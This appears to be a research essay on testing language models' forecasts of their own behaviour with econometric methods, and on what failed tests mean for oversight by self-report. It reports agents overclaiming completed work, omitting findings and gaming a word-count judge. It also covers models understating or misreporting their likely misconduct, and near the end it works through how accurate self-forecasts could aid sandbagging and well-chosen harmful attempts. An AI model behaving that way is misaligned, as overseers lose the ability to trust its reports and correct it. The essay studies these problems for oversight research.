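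The assumption about information is the easiest to check. The researcher can put the missing fact in the prompt and ask again. If the errors still vary with that fact, the model is wasting information. If they no longer do, it probably lacked the information before. (Asking about one situation and observing another also breaks this assumption.)

### Random error in the answers

Suppose a model holds a rational belief $b$ about its chance of success but states $f = b + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the researcher averages $k$ answers with independent errors, the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is

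$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2/k}.$$

With a belief variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.02, the slope is 0.67 for single answers and 0.95 for the average of ten. The single answers look too extreme even though the beliefs behind them are exactly right. Such noise is common in economic surveys. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, attribute 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error to noise, an amount comparable to the contribution of bias.

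Two answers per task are enough for a correction. If their errors are independent, the covariance between the two answers equals $\mathrm{Var}(b)$, so

$$\beta_{\text{belief}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, f_1)}{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, f_2)}$$

gives the slope for the belief itself.

Both methods fail if the errors are not independent. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from the wording of the question, and all ten answers use the same wording. Averaging reduces only the other half, and the slope rises to just 0.78. The researcher should vary the wording as well as repeat the question. Asking for several estimates in one reply does not make the errors independent either. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that a model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang also found that asking for a weight on each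 estimate raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, whereas using those weights in the average changed it by only about 0.05 points.

Blandfort and Pawar checked whether noise could explain their weak correlations by comparing two halves of the forecasts they collected. The halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. Even at 0.8, removing the noise would raise a correlation of 0.24 only to about 0.27. This rules out random variation between runs as the main explanation, but not errors that a particular wording produces every time.

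D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that the slope cannot test rationality if a researcher has only one answer per task and knows nothing about the noise. They also show that a weaker test is possible if the noise is limited. If the variance of beliefs is at least twice that of the noise, and the noise is not negatively correlated with the errors in the outcomes, a rational forecaster's slope must be at least 2/3. A slope clearly below 2/3 would then be evidence that the model is not rational.

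Whether to test the belief or the report depends on the purpose. An overseer who will see only one answer should test single answers, because a stated 90% is misleading if the predicted outcome happens 75% of the time, whatever the cause. A researcher who wants to know whether the model understands itself should test the average of its answers. Psychologists had a similar dispute after some proposed that people's overconfidence was a by-product of random error in their judgements. Harvey (1997) objected that those making this proposal seemed to be using "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain.

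### Rounding

Rounding usually does little harm. Rounding to the nearest 10% adds an error variance of about $0.1^2/12 = 0.0008$, which would lower the slope in the example above only from 1 to 0.98. Answers that people or models give by default are a bigger problem. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examines the probabilities Americans stated for returns on shares and finds that at least 65% of the "50%" answers contained no information.

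Language models often forecast zero by default. A model that misuses a tool in 3% of cases and rounds this down to 0% will fail a test with enough runs. Testers can avoid this by asking for a finer answer, such as the number of cases in a thousand. But rounding probably does not explain the zeros Blandfort and Pawar found. When they used prompts that discouraged zeros or supplied a base rate, the models gave more non-zero forecasts, but these correlated less well with behaviour. If the models had held correctly ordered beliefs and rounded them down, the correlation should have risen.

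Changing the response scale can also create new errors. Jhang found that on smaller scales, models' answers matched percentages in the prompt less often but were further from the correct probabilities. The models may have been copying less, or the smaller scales may only have made those percentages harder to give.

### Repeated wordings and many tests

Noise in the forecasts changes the slope itself. Dependence between observations leaves the slope alone but makes its standard error look too small. For the mean error, if each request appears in $m$ wordings and errors on the same request have a correlation of $\rho$, the true variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

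$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Gondil's refusal study uses three wordings per request, so a $\rho$ of 0.8 would make the factor 2.6, and the 900 observations would carry about as much information as 350 independent ones. A test at the 5% level that ignored this would reject an unbiased forecaster about 22% of the time.

The solution is to treat each request as the unit of analysis. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) do this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* when they calculate confidence intervals for models that forecast world events. They repeatedly draw questions at random, with replacement, and keep all the runs of each question together, so the variation between samples reflects the number of questions rather than the number of runs.

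Running many tests also produces false rejections, but researchers can correct for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so in a study of twelve models and nine behaviours, each of the 108 tests would need a p-value below about 0.0005 to reject. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value too large to reject.

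Jhang used Holm's method on 45 tests specified before the main data collection, and 11 confirmed the expected effect. Only one of these effects exceeded the size Jhang had decided in advance would matter.

### Biases that do not last

A bias can be real in past forecasts and still be useless for correcting later ones. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested this on American surveys. At each date, they estimated the bias from earlier forecasts only, used it to correct the next forecast, and compared the squared errors with and without the correction.

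| Forecasts | Correction | Squared error, correction fitted to all the data | Squared error, correction fitted to past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' 10-year Treasury yield | Mean error | 32% lower | 30% lower |
| Professionals' real GDP growth | Mincer–Zarnowitz line | Almost unchanged | 15% higher |
| Households' inflation, individual answers | Mincer–Zarnowitz line | 88% lower | 62% lower |
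| Households' inflation, average answer | Mincer–Zarnowitz line | 36% lower | 149% higher |

(The household figures come from two surveys, the Michigan survey for individual answers and the much shorter Survey of Consumer Expectations for the average.)

The Mincer–Zarnowitz correction made the professionals' average forecast worse for nine of twelve macroeconomic variables, and none of the three improvements was statistically significant. Corrections based on recent revisions had the same problem. They would have improved GDP forecasts after the 2008 financial crisis, when forecasters reacted too slowly, but in 2020 they would have pushed forecasts further down just before the economy rebounded.

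Some biases did last. Professionals kept expecting higher interest rates than actually occurred. Forecasters who had been above the average forecast also tended to be too high the next time, for all 23 variables. Asking the same forecaster ten times would not remove these persistent differences, because they are not the random error described earlier.

Eva and Winkler argue that a bias counts against rational expectations only if someone could have used it to improve forecasts at the time. This standard is hard to meet because a correction fitted to less data is less precise, and correcting a real but small bias may not improve forecasts. They accept that their tests have less power when a bias is stable, but think most of the failures are more likely due to the bias changing over time.

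This objection to ordinary tests is weaker for a fixed version of a language model, because its weights do not change and a researcher can run it on as many new tasks as the budget allows. Fitting the correction on half the tasks and checking it on the other half shows whether the correction overfits, but not whether it will still work after the model's next update.

Updating a model can reverse the bias in its forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of success but succeeds 60% of the time, so its overseer subtracts 10 points. If an update raises its success rate to 75% but doesn't change its forecasts, the raw forecasts become 5 points too low and the corrected ones 15 points too low. In a real example, an overseer who had learned to divide GPT-5.6 Sol's running-time forecasts by three and then did the same with GPT-6 Astra's would have estimated Astra's running times at less than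 half their true length.

To detect this, a researcher can run the same tasks on both versions and fit

$$y = \alpha + \beta f + \gamma D + \delta D f + u,$$

where $D$ is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the old correction still applies. Pooling the two versions without these terms would estimate a bias that might belong to neither.

### Forecasters with other aims

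A forecaster may also have a reason to avoid one kind of error more than the other. Suppose overstating a harmful act costs $k$ times as much as understating it by the same amount. A forecaster who believes the act has probability $p$ then chooses $f$ to minimise

$$p(1-f)^2 + k(1-p)f^2,$$

which gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The forecaster divides the odds of each belief by $k$. With $k = 3$, a belief of 0.30 becomes a forecast of 0.125, and a belief of 0.50 becomes 0.25. The ordinary test classifies these forecasts as biased, although they are the best possible for that aim. They also contain all the forecaster's information, since an overseer who knew $k$ could recover the beliefs by multiplying the forecast odds by $k$.

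This explanation makes a prediction that a researcher can test. In log-odds, the equation becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log k + \log\frac{f}{1-f},$$

which is the logistic regression described earlier, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of $\log k$. A slope clearly different from 1 would therefore count against a constant asymmetry. So would different intercepts for different topics, unless the forecaster had reason to care more about some topics than others.

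*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) developed a general version of this test. If the only evidence is an average error, some degree of asymmetry can always explain it. But each further piece of information, such as the previous error, gives its own estimate of the asymmetry. For a rational forecaster with a constant aim, these estimates should differ only by chance, and the test rejects if they differ by more than chance would explain.

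Elliott and colleagues applied their test to 108 professional forecasters of American output growth, 90 of whom had forecast too low on average. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected rationality for 29 of them at the 5% level. When Elliott and colleagues allowed for asymmetric losses, the rejection rate was close to the 5% expected by chance for most choices of the information used in the test. The asymmetry needed was modest, with an overestimate of growth typically treated as up to about twice as bad as an underestimate. But they warn that their test has little power on such short records, so passing it does not establish that a forecaster was rational.

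In a second survey, the ordinary test rejected rationality at the 10% level for six of fifteen forecasters from banks and none of six academics. Academics have less reason to prefer one kind of error, so the difference gives some support to the idea that such preferences can lead to rejections. The survey included too few forecasters to settle the matter, but evidence about their motives is useful because it does not come from the forecast errors themselves.

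Elliott and colleagues also suggest judging the explanation by how much asymmetry it requires. If a model in Blandfort and Pawar's study believed the average rate of tool misuse in the scored cases, 42%, but forecast none because it rounded down a figure below 0.5%, overstating would have to be penalised at least 140 times as heavily as understating. A mistaken belief, or an answer that states a policy rather than a frequency, seems more likely than such a lopsided penalty.

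### What approval training does to stated probabilities

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters might dislike an admission of likely misconduct more than a false reassurance, which would teach a model to bias its forecasts as if $k$ were above 1. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how this later stage of training affects stated probabilities, though its scenarios concern people's exams, projects and health, not the model's own conduct.

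They asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome in each of 60 scenarios and, separately, for the probability of the corresponding bad outcome. Their score is

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{good}) - \big[100 - P(\text{bad})\big],$$

in percentage points. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, which the paper calls optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, −5.1 and −7.7. All 16 differed significantly from zero after a Bonferroni correction.

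The score is $P(\text{good}) + P(\text{bad}) - 100$, which treats good and bad outcomes alike, so a model that exaggerated only the chance of failure would also look "optimistic". GPT-5.4-mini scored 13.1 because it inflated whichever outcome it was asked about, giving the good outcomes 57% on average and the bad ones 56%.

A consistently flattering forecaster would score zero. If it believed success had a 70% chance and tripled the odds in favour of good news, it would state 87.5% for success and 12.5% for failure. These sum to 100%, so the score cannot detect the kind of bias that asymmetric loss produces. Cho and Koshiyama found that the results were almost the same whether the scenario was about "you" or "your friend", but for the same reason, this does not rule out an effort to please the user.

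The benchmark does show that post-training can greatly change stated probabilities. When Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training, the score fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41. The models correctly repeated probabilities stated in the scenario, so the distortion arose only when they had to estimate one. The form of the question also mattered. In a small pilot, six of seven models had negative scores when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. A correction fitted to one kind of question may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

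### Separating ignorance from misreporting

Deliberate misreporting fits the same equation. A model that forecasts 12.5% may believe that figure, or it may believe 30% and report less, either because it learned to in training or because it is trying to mislead its overseer. The forecasts and outcomes would be identical in all three cases, so no regression on them can tell the cases apart unless a researcher also changes something else.

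One way to check for ignorance is to reward accuracy. If the forecasts then move closer to the model's behaviour, the model probably had access to the relevant information, although it may only have thought harder. If the forecasts don't change, the model may be ignorant, may not believe the reward is real, or may put another goal first. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their incentive experiments could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

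They also borrowed methods that let people admit something without saying so directly. In a list experiment, some respondents count how many statements on a list are true of them, and others do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the average counts shows how often the sensitive statement is true, but no single count reveals whether it is true of that respondent. The list experiment recovered nothing in the cases where the models' direct forecasts had failed, even though it was large enough to detect a useful effect. This is evidence against a model that could predict its behaviour correctly and withheld the prediction only for lack of deniability. However, a model trained to deny misconduct in every form, or one that recognised the purpose of the method, would give the same result.

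Rewriting the question in slang and adding that models do this all the time had more effect on one model, Llama 4 Maverick. It had forecast no tool misuse in any of 23 situations. With the new wording it gave non-zero forecasts for nine, and its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The wording did not work on the other models. Blandfort and Pawar report that the result held up in repeated batches, but the batches used the same 23 situations and the same measured behaviour. The repeats show that the forecasts are stable, but the correlation could still be due to chance, since it came from one of several wordings.

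The opposite change, making the misconduct more explicit, sharply lowered some forecasts. When a prompt described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer to earn points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to zero. The answer evidently depends on how bad the behaviour sounds, but the model might sincerely expect to avoid something it now recognises as cheating.

Much of the flattering shift in models' forecasts about themselves disappears when they are asked about AI agents in general instead. So a model can produce a less flattering estimate, but it may not believe that the estimate applies to itself. It could honestly and wrongly think it behaves better than most. Simple self-protection is a less likely explanation, because when Blandfort and Pawar asked six models about one another by name, all six denied that any of them would ever misuse a tool. A model protecting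 its own reputation would have no obvious reason to protect its competitors'.

Internal probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, so they don't rely on its stated answer. Sarfati and colleagues trained one to predict whether each of an 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts of world events would prove correct. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

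The probe and the model's stated confidence discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so this result may not mean that the model has information missing from its stated forecasts. The probe's advantage was in getting the level of its forecasts right, which it learned from thousands of known outcomes. Recalibrating the stated forecasts might work as well. In a separate experiment on mathematics, recalibrated statements from a model trained for calibration had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

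The result for a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, is better evidence of unstated information. Its probe also discriminated better than its statements, with an AUROC 0.11 higher after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed a probability. But as with the classifiers in *Masked by Consensus*, the probe's success does not show that the model could report the information.

A more informative experiment would train the probe on forecasts the model has little reason to distort, such as whether it will finish a harmless task, and then apply it to forecasts of misconduct. If the probe stayed accurate and the model's stated forecasts were well below the probe's, misreporting would be a more plausible explanation than ignorance. If the probe also failed, the model might be ignorant, or the probe might not transfer to forecasts of misconduct.

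## What a rejection implies for oversight by self-report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A model's self-reports could help at every stage. An auditor can ask the model whether it would misuse a tool, a monitor can ask whether its task is going wrong, and an investigator can ask what it did. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) warns that because self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect, people will probably expect them to prove more than they can.

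The failed tests of rationality suggest a simple argument against relying on it:

1. Oversight by self-report works only if a model's reports track its conduct.
2. Tests reject the rationality of models' self-forecasts.
3. Overseers should therefore not rely on those forecasts.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a forecast can track behaviour without being rational. The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true of most self-forecasts that researchers have tested, although the evidence usually concerns the mean error rather than the full regression.

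### Biased forecasts that still help

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for open conjectures failed the joint test overwhelmingly. Yet the model settled three of the nine conjectures it rated at 80% or more, and only three of the 61 it rated below 70%. Someone with enough computing time for just a few conjectures would have done well to start with the highest forecasts. (The numbers are small.)

The argument is wrong because rejecting rationality does not show that the self-forecast adds nothing. In the encompassing regression, rationality requires $b_1 = 1$, and the self-forecast adds nothing only if $b_1 = 0$. If $b_1$ is estimated at 0.5 with enough data to reject both values, the overseer should keep the forecast and give it half weight.

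Inefficiency is also a reason to combine self-forecasts with other evidence. If a model underestimates how often it will refuse requests about weapons and overestimates how often it will refuse requests about fraud, the overseer can correct both errors by adding the topic to the regression. But the gains from combining sources may be modest. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a statistical model to combine self-forecasts with other models' measured behaviour, it did about as well on each evaluation as the better of the two sources alone.

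### The limits of recalibration

Recalibrating GPT-5.2-Codex's patch reviews corrected their level but left them barely able to tell good patches from bad. Recalibration also requires outcomes from the same kind of situation. Suppose an agent gives a warning four times as often before tasks it will fail as before tasks it will complete. If it fails 20% of the tasks in testing, the chance of failure after a warning is

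$$\frac{4 \times 0.20}{4 \times 0.20 + 0.80} = 50\%.$$

If users give the model easier tasks and it fails only 2% of them, the same warning means a 7.5% chance of failure, but a correction fitted in testing would still give 50%. An overseer who knew the new failure rate could redo the calculation, but only if the warnings still separated failures from successes as well as they did in testing. They may not, because models' self-assessments get worse in unfamiliar conditions, according to earlier evidence cited in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper.

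Observed outcomes are scarcest for the acts that overseers most want to prevent. To estimate the rate of an act with a standard error of a fifth of that rate, a researcher needs to observe the act about 25 times. If the act happens in 0.5% of runs, that takes about 5,000 runs. The correction would also fail if a model were deliberately misreporting and changed how much it distorted its answers.

A sounder conclusion is therefore that overseers should not take self-forecasts at face value, or use corrected forecasts where they cannot observe outcomes. This is weaker than the original conclusion but still rules out some of the uses developers would find most valuable.

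### Why a pass is not a reason for trust

The opposite mistake is to treat a model that passes as trustworthy. Suppose a model forecasts that it will never commit some serious act, and its true rate is 0.5%. The chance that the act does not occur in 200 independent trials is

$$0.995^{200} = 37\%.$$

The researcher would then have 200 correct forecasts out of 200 for a model that would commit the act about 5,000 times in a million uses. The researcher would need about 600 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the act even once. After 200 trials without the act, the data are still compatible with a rate of up to 1.5% at the 95% level.

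A single occurrence refutes a forecast of exactly 0%, but small positive forecasts are harder to reject. If the model forecasts 0.1%, one occurrence in 200 trials is not surprising, since the behaviour would occur at least once 18% of the time even if the forecast were right. Rejecting the forecast at the 5% level takes at least two occurrences, which a true rate of 0.5% would produce only about 26% of the time. Detecting this fivefold understatement with 80% power takes roughly 1,100 trials.

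More trials would not expose a model that forecasts accurately only where someone checks, because the regression on checked cases would still give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Deliberate deception could cause this pattern, but so could training, which can correct forecasts only where developers have outcomes to compare them with. Forecasts about unmeasured conduct may therefore remain poor.

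The overseer can remove part of the problem by waiting until the model has made its forecasts and then choosing at random which ones to check, so that the forecasts cannot depend on the choice. This works for tasks in ordinary use, where the overseer can examine the logs, but not for dangerous situations that the overseer must stage, because a model may detect the staging and behave differently.

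### What each use requires

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the overseer does with the forecast.

| Use | What the forecasts must get right | Cost of a wrong forecast | Is the evidence sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Which situations deserve a closer look | A wasted test | Yes, if forecasts only add tests |
| Routing doubtful cases to people | Which cases are likelier to go wrong | A missed error or an unnecessary review | For some models, after a trial on similar cases |
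| Letting agents decline tasks | Whether the chance of success is above a threshold | A failed task or a missed opportunity | Where failure is cheap |
| Supporting a claim of safety | The rates of rare, serious acts in real use | Undetected harm | No |

Self-reports need the least accuracy when auditors use them to choose what to test, because the test exposes a false lead. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained small add-ons that make a fine-tuned model describe behaviour it has learned but does not normally mention, such as switching to French after a rare trigger. They recorded how the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data differed from its activity on neutral text, and trained the add-on to keep that difference active while the model answered general questions about itself. The reports identified the hidden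 behaviour in all seven models that had one. An earlier method missed some behaviours completely, and in those cases more than 95% of its reports described behaviours the model did not have. An auditor who tested each report would lose some time to these errors, but would be badly misled by believing the reports without testing them.

The form of the question also affects how useful a forecast is for choosing tests. If a model answers 0% for every situation, its forecasts don't help an auditor decide where to start. When models saw only descriptions, Blandfort and Pawar got a correlation with behaviour of 0.22 by asking which of two situations was more likely to produce it, compared with 0.04 for direct forecasts. Running the models on newly written scenarios used the most resources of any method they tried and reached only 0.14 overall, though it reached 0.56 for blackmail, leaking and letting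 someone die. The correlation with other models' measured behaviour was 0.53, so self-forecasts are most useful for situations in which nobody has measured any model. A low forecast should not be a reason to drop a test, because it may only reflect the flattering shift.

Routing requires forecasts that rank cases well. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) argues that well-calibrated confidence would let a system refer doubtful cases to an expert. But if experts can review only a fixed number of cases, a good ranking is enough, and a constant bias does no harm. Whether the evidence supports routing depends on the model. Sending lower-rated refusal forecasts to a person would catch about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only about a fifth of GPT-5.2's.

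An agent that declines tasks needs the right level as well as the right ranking. If success gains $G$ and failure costs $L$, it should attempt a task when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

When a failure loses three times what a success gains, an agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above 75%. If its forecasts are consistently 15 points too high, the overseer can raise the threshold to 90% without changing the agent. But the agent produces no outcomes on the tasks it declines, and the overseer needs those outcomes to check the correction. If failure is safe, the overseer can keep the correction up to date by making the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it would have declined.

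*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a small study, concludes that models' stated confidence is too unreliable for deciding when they should abandon failing attempts. That may be too pessimistic where mistakes do little harm. In Lin and colleagues' study, stopping agents when they called a task impossible would have saved many tokens while lowering the success rate only slightly. The same error rate would be unacceptable where a needless stop, or a failure to stop, could cause serious harm.

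Evidence must meet the highest standard when developers use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Self-forecasts could support a safety case only if they accurately predicted how often a model would do rare things in real use, even though the model might have reason to misreport. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not reassure anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that a model's answers are unlikely to cover how it behaves after a jailbreak, an input designed to override its safety training. A model asked what it would do after receiving a jailbreak generally responds differently from one that has received it.

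*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers a different kind of evidence, the safeguards that prevent or detect harmful actions, and finds the argument for safety strongest when developers regularly test those safeguards against deliberate attacks. By that standard, self-forecasts add little to a safety case. Developers can check the forecasts only by measuring the behaviour, and those measurements can support the case directly.

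The main reason to want self-forecasts is that if they prove accurate in measured situations, they might be trusted in unmeasured ones. This could work if accuracy carried over, but so far the evidence is against that. Training improved forecasts mainly for the kinds of behaviour it covered, and other models' behaviour usually predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

### Reports made afterwards

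Models can also report what they have already done. These reports require no prediction, and the agent usually has a record of its actions in context. Perfect accuracy is a reasonable standard for questions that the record settles, such as whether the agent opened a file, though it is an unfair one for yes-or-no forecasts.

Models' ordinary reports about their own work are often unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared their final reports with logs of what the models had read. The files always fitted within the model's context, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not disclose the omission.

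Their counts also show that a claim of completeness is unreliable. Agents covered every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if the agents made the claim in all 366 complete runs, it was true only 47% of the time. A yes-or-no forecast that was right this rarely would fail Manski's condition, although these agents were describing the past. Agents that made the false claim also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

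Agents may leave information they have out of their reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which tests had failed. Agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly. A separate model could answer 52.0% from the agents' routine reports and 92.7% from the full record. The agents did barely better than the separate model with the full record, so their answers save the overseer reading time but need no privileged access. An overseer who doesn't know about a problem may also not know to ask about it.

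OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models more candid by rewarding their reports separately from their answers. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and was then told to confess. It had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated could keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

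Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why training should favour honest confessions even when the judge can be fooled. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. If denying the trick would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, admitting it is the better policy as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. Convincing the judge of a true admission should be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

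One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to label sentences with the required length even when their real length was different, and the judge became less accurate at detecting violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

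Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model failed to admit must be higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of the responses, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as not noticing a mistake. Results varied between tests. On one test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse with training, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to avoid a high score.

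These results are more encouraging than the evidence on forecasts, but they do not show that a model can predict its conduct, because confessing requires it to recognise a violation in a response it can see, not to know how often it would commit one. Confessions also come too late to prevent the act, and Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. They hope that confessions will stay useful if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. This is a growing concern, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

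For now, overseers should check retrospective reports against logs wherever they can. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, so checking the result is not enough. It cites a recommendation to tie each status report to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system. An investigator could then verify a claim without reading the whole log.

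### Whether to improve self-forecasts

Better self-forecasts would let agents decline tasks they are likely to fail, give users realistic estimates and direct human attention to the riskiest cases. But Barkan and colleagues point out that the same ability would help an agent choose which harmful actions to attempt. A failed cyberattack can alert the target, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous.

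An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities for a harmful act, with a 95% chance of success in 20 of them and 30% in the other 80, and it is shut down after its first failure. An overconfident agent that takes every opportunity in random order would average less than one success before it fails. An agent with accurate forecasts would attempt only the 20 with a 95% chance and average about 12 successes.

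Accurate self-forecasts would also help a model sandbag. Suppose a model aims to score 50% on a test of dangerous abilities and predicts that it would score 90% at full effort. It might try its best on five ninths of the questions and deliberately fail the rest. If it would actually score only 60% at full effort, it will end up with about 33%. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. That seems likely when evaluators know roughly what score to expect, but otherwise they might just conclude that the model is weaker.

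Overseers can get some of the benefits without the risk by recalibrating forecasts privately, which gives them better probabilities but leaves the model as overconfident as before. Recalibration cannot replace better forecasts when the model cannot tell which tasks it will fail. Developers who want to train that ability could start with ordinary work and leave out tasks such as evading a monitor. The narrow transfer that Blandfort and Pawar found would then be an advantage, although it may not hold for more capable models. Barkan and colleagues recommend measuring forecasts on tasks in which models try to evade monitors, which would show whether the dangerous form of the ability is improving.

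### A reporting standard

There appears to be no published standard for testing self-forecasts. A useful one would require researchers to publish the intercept and slope of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, with confidence intervals and the joint test. When computing the intervals, they should treat repeated runs and wordings of one request as a single unit. For rare acts, the number of occurrences matters more than the slope, and researchers should give the highest rate the data do not rule out. For yes-or-no forecasts, they should publish the full table of forecasts and outcomes so readers can check Manski's condition.

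They should also include at least one outside forecast of the same outcomes, preferably one based on the measured behaviour of other models, and report both coefficients of the encompassing regression. Without an outside forecast, readers cannot tell whether asking the model added any information. Always forecasting the average rate is an easy additional comparison, and many of the self-forecasts in published studies would fail to beat it.

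Researchers should choose prompts and fit corrections on one set of situations and report results on another. Blandfort and Pawar's study comes closest to this. They reported correlations and mean errors but not intercepts and slopes, which anyone can calculate from the forecasts and measured behaviour they released.

Finally, developers should repeat the test after every model update, and after any change to the agent's tools or instructions that could affect its behaviour. If the errors are independent, detecting a 10-point change in the mean error with 80% power takes about 400 tasks on each version. Running both versions on the same tasks would usually reduce that number. Until the new results are in, an overseer should not rely on the old correction.
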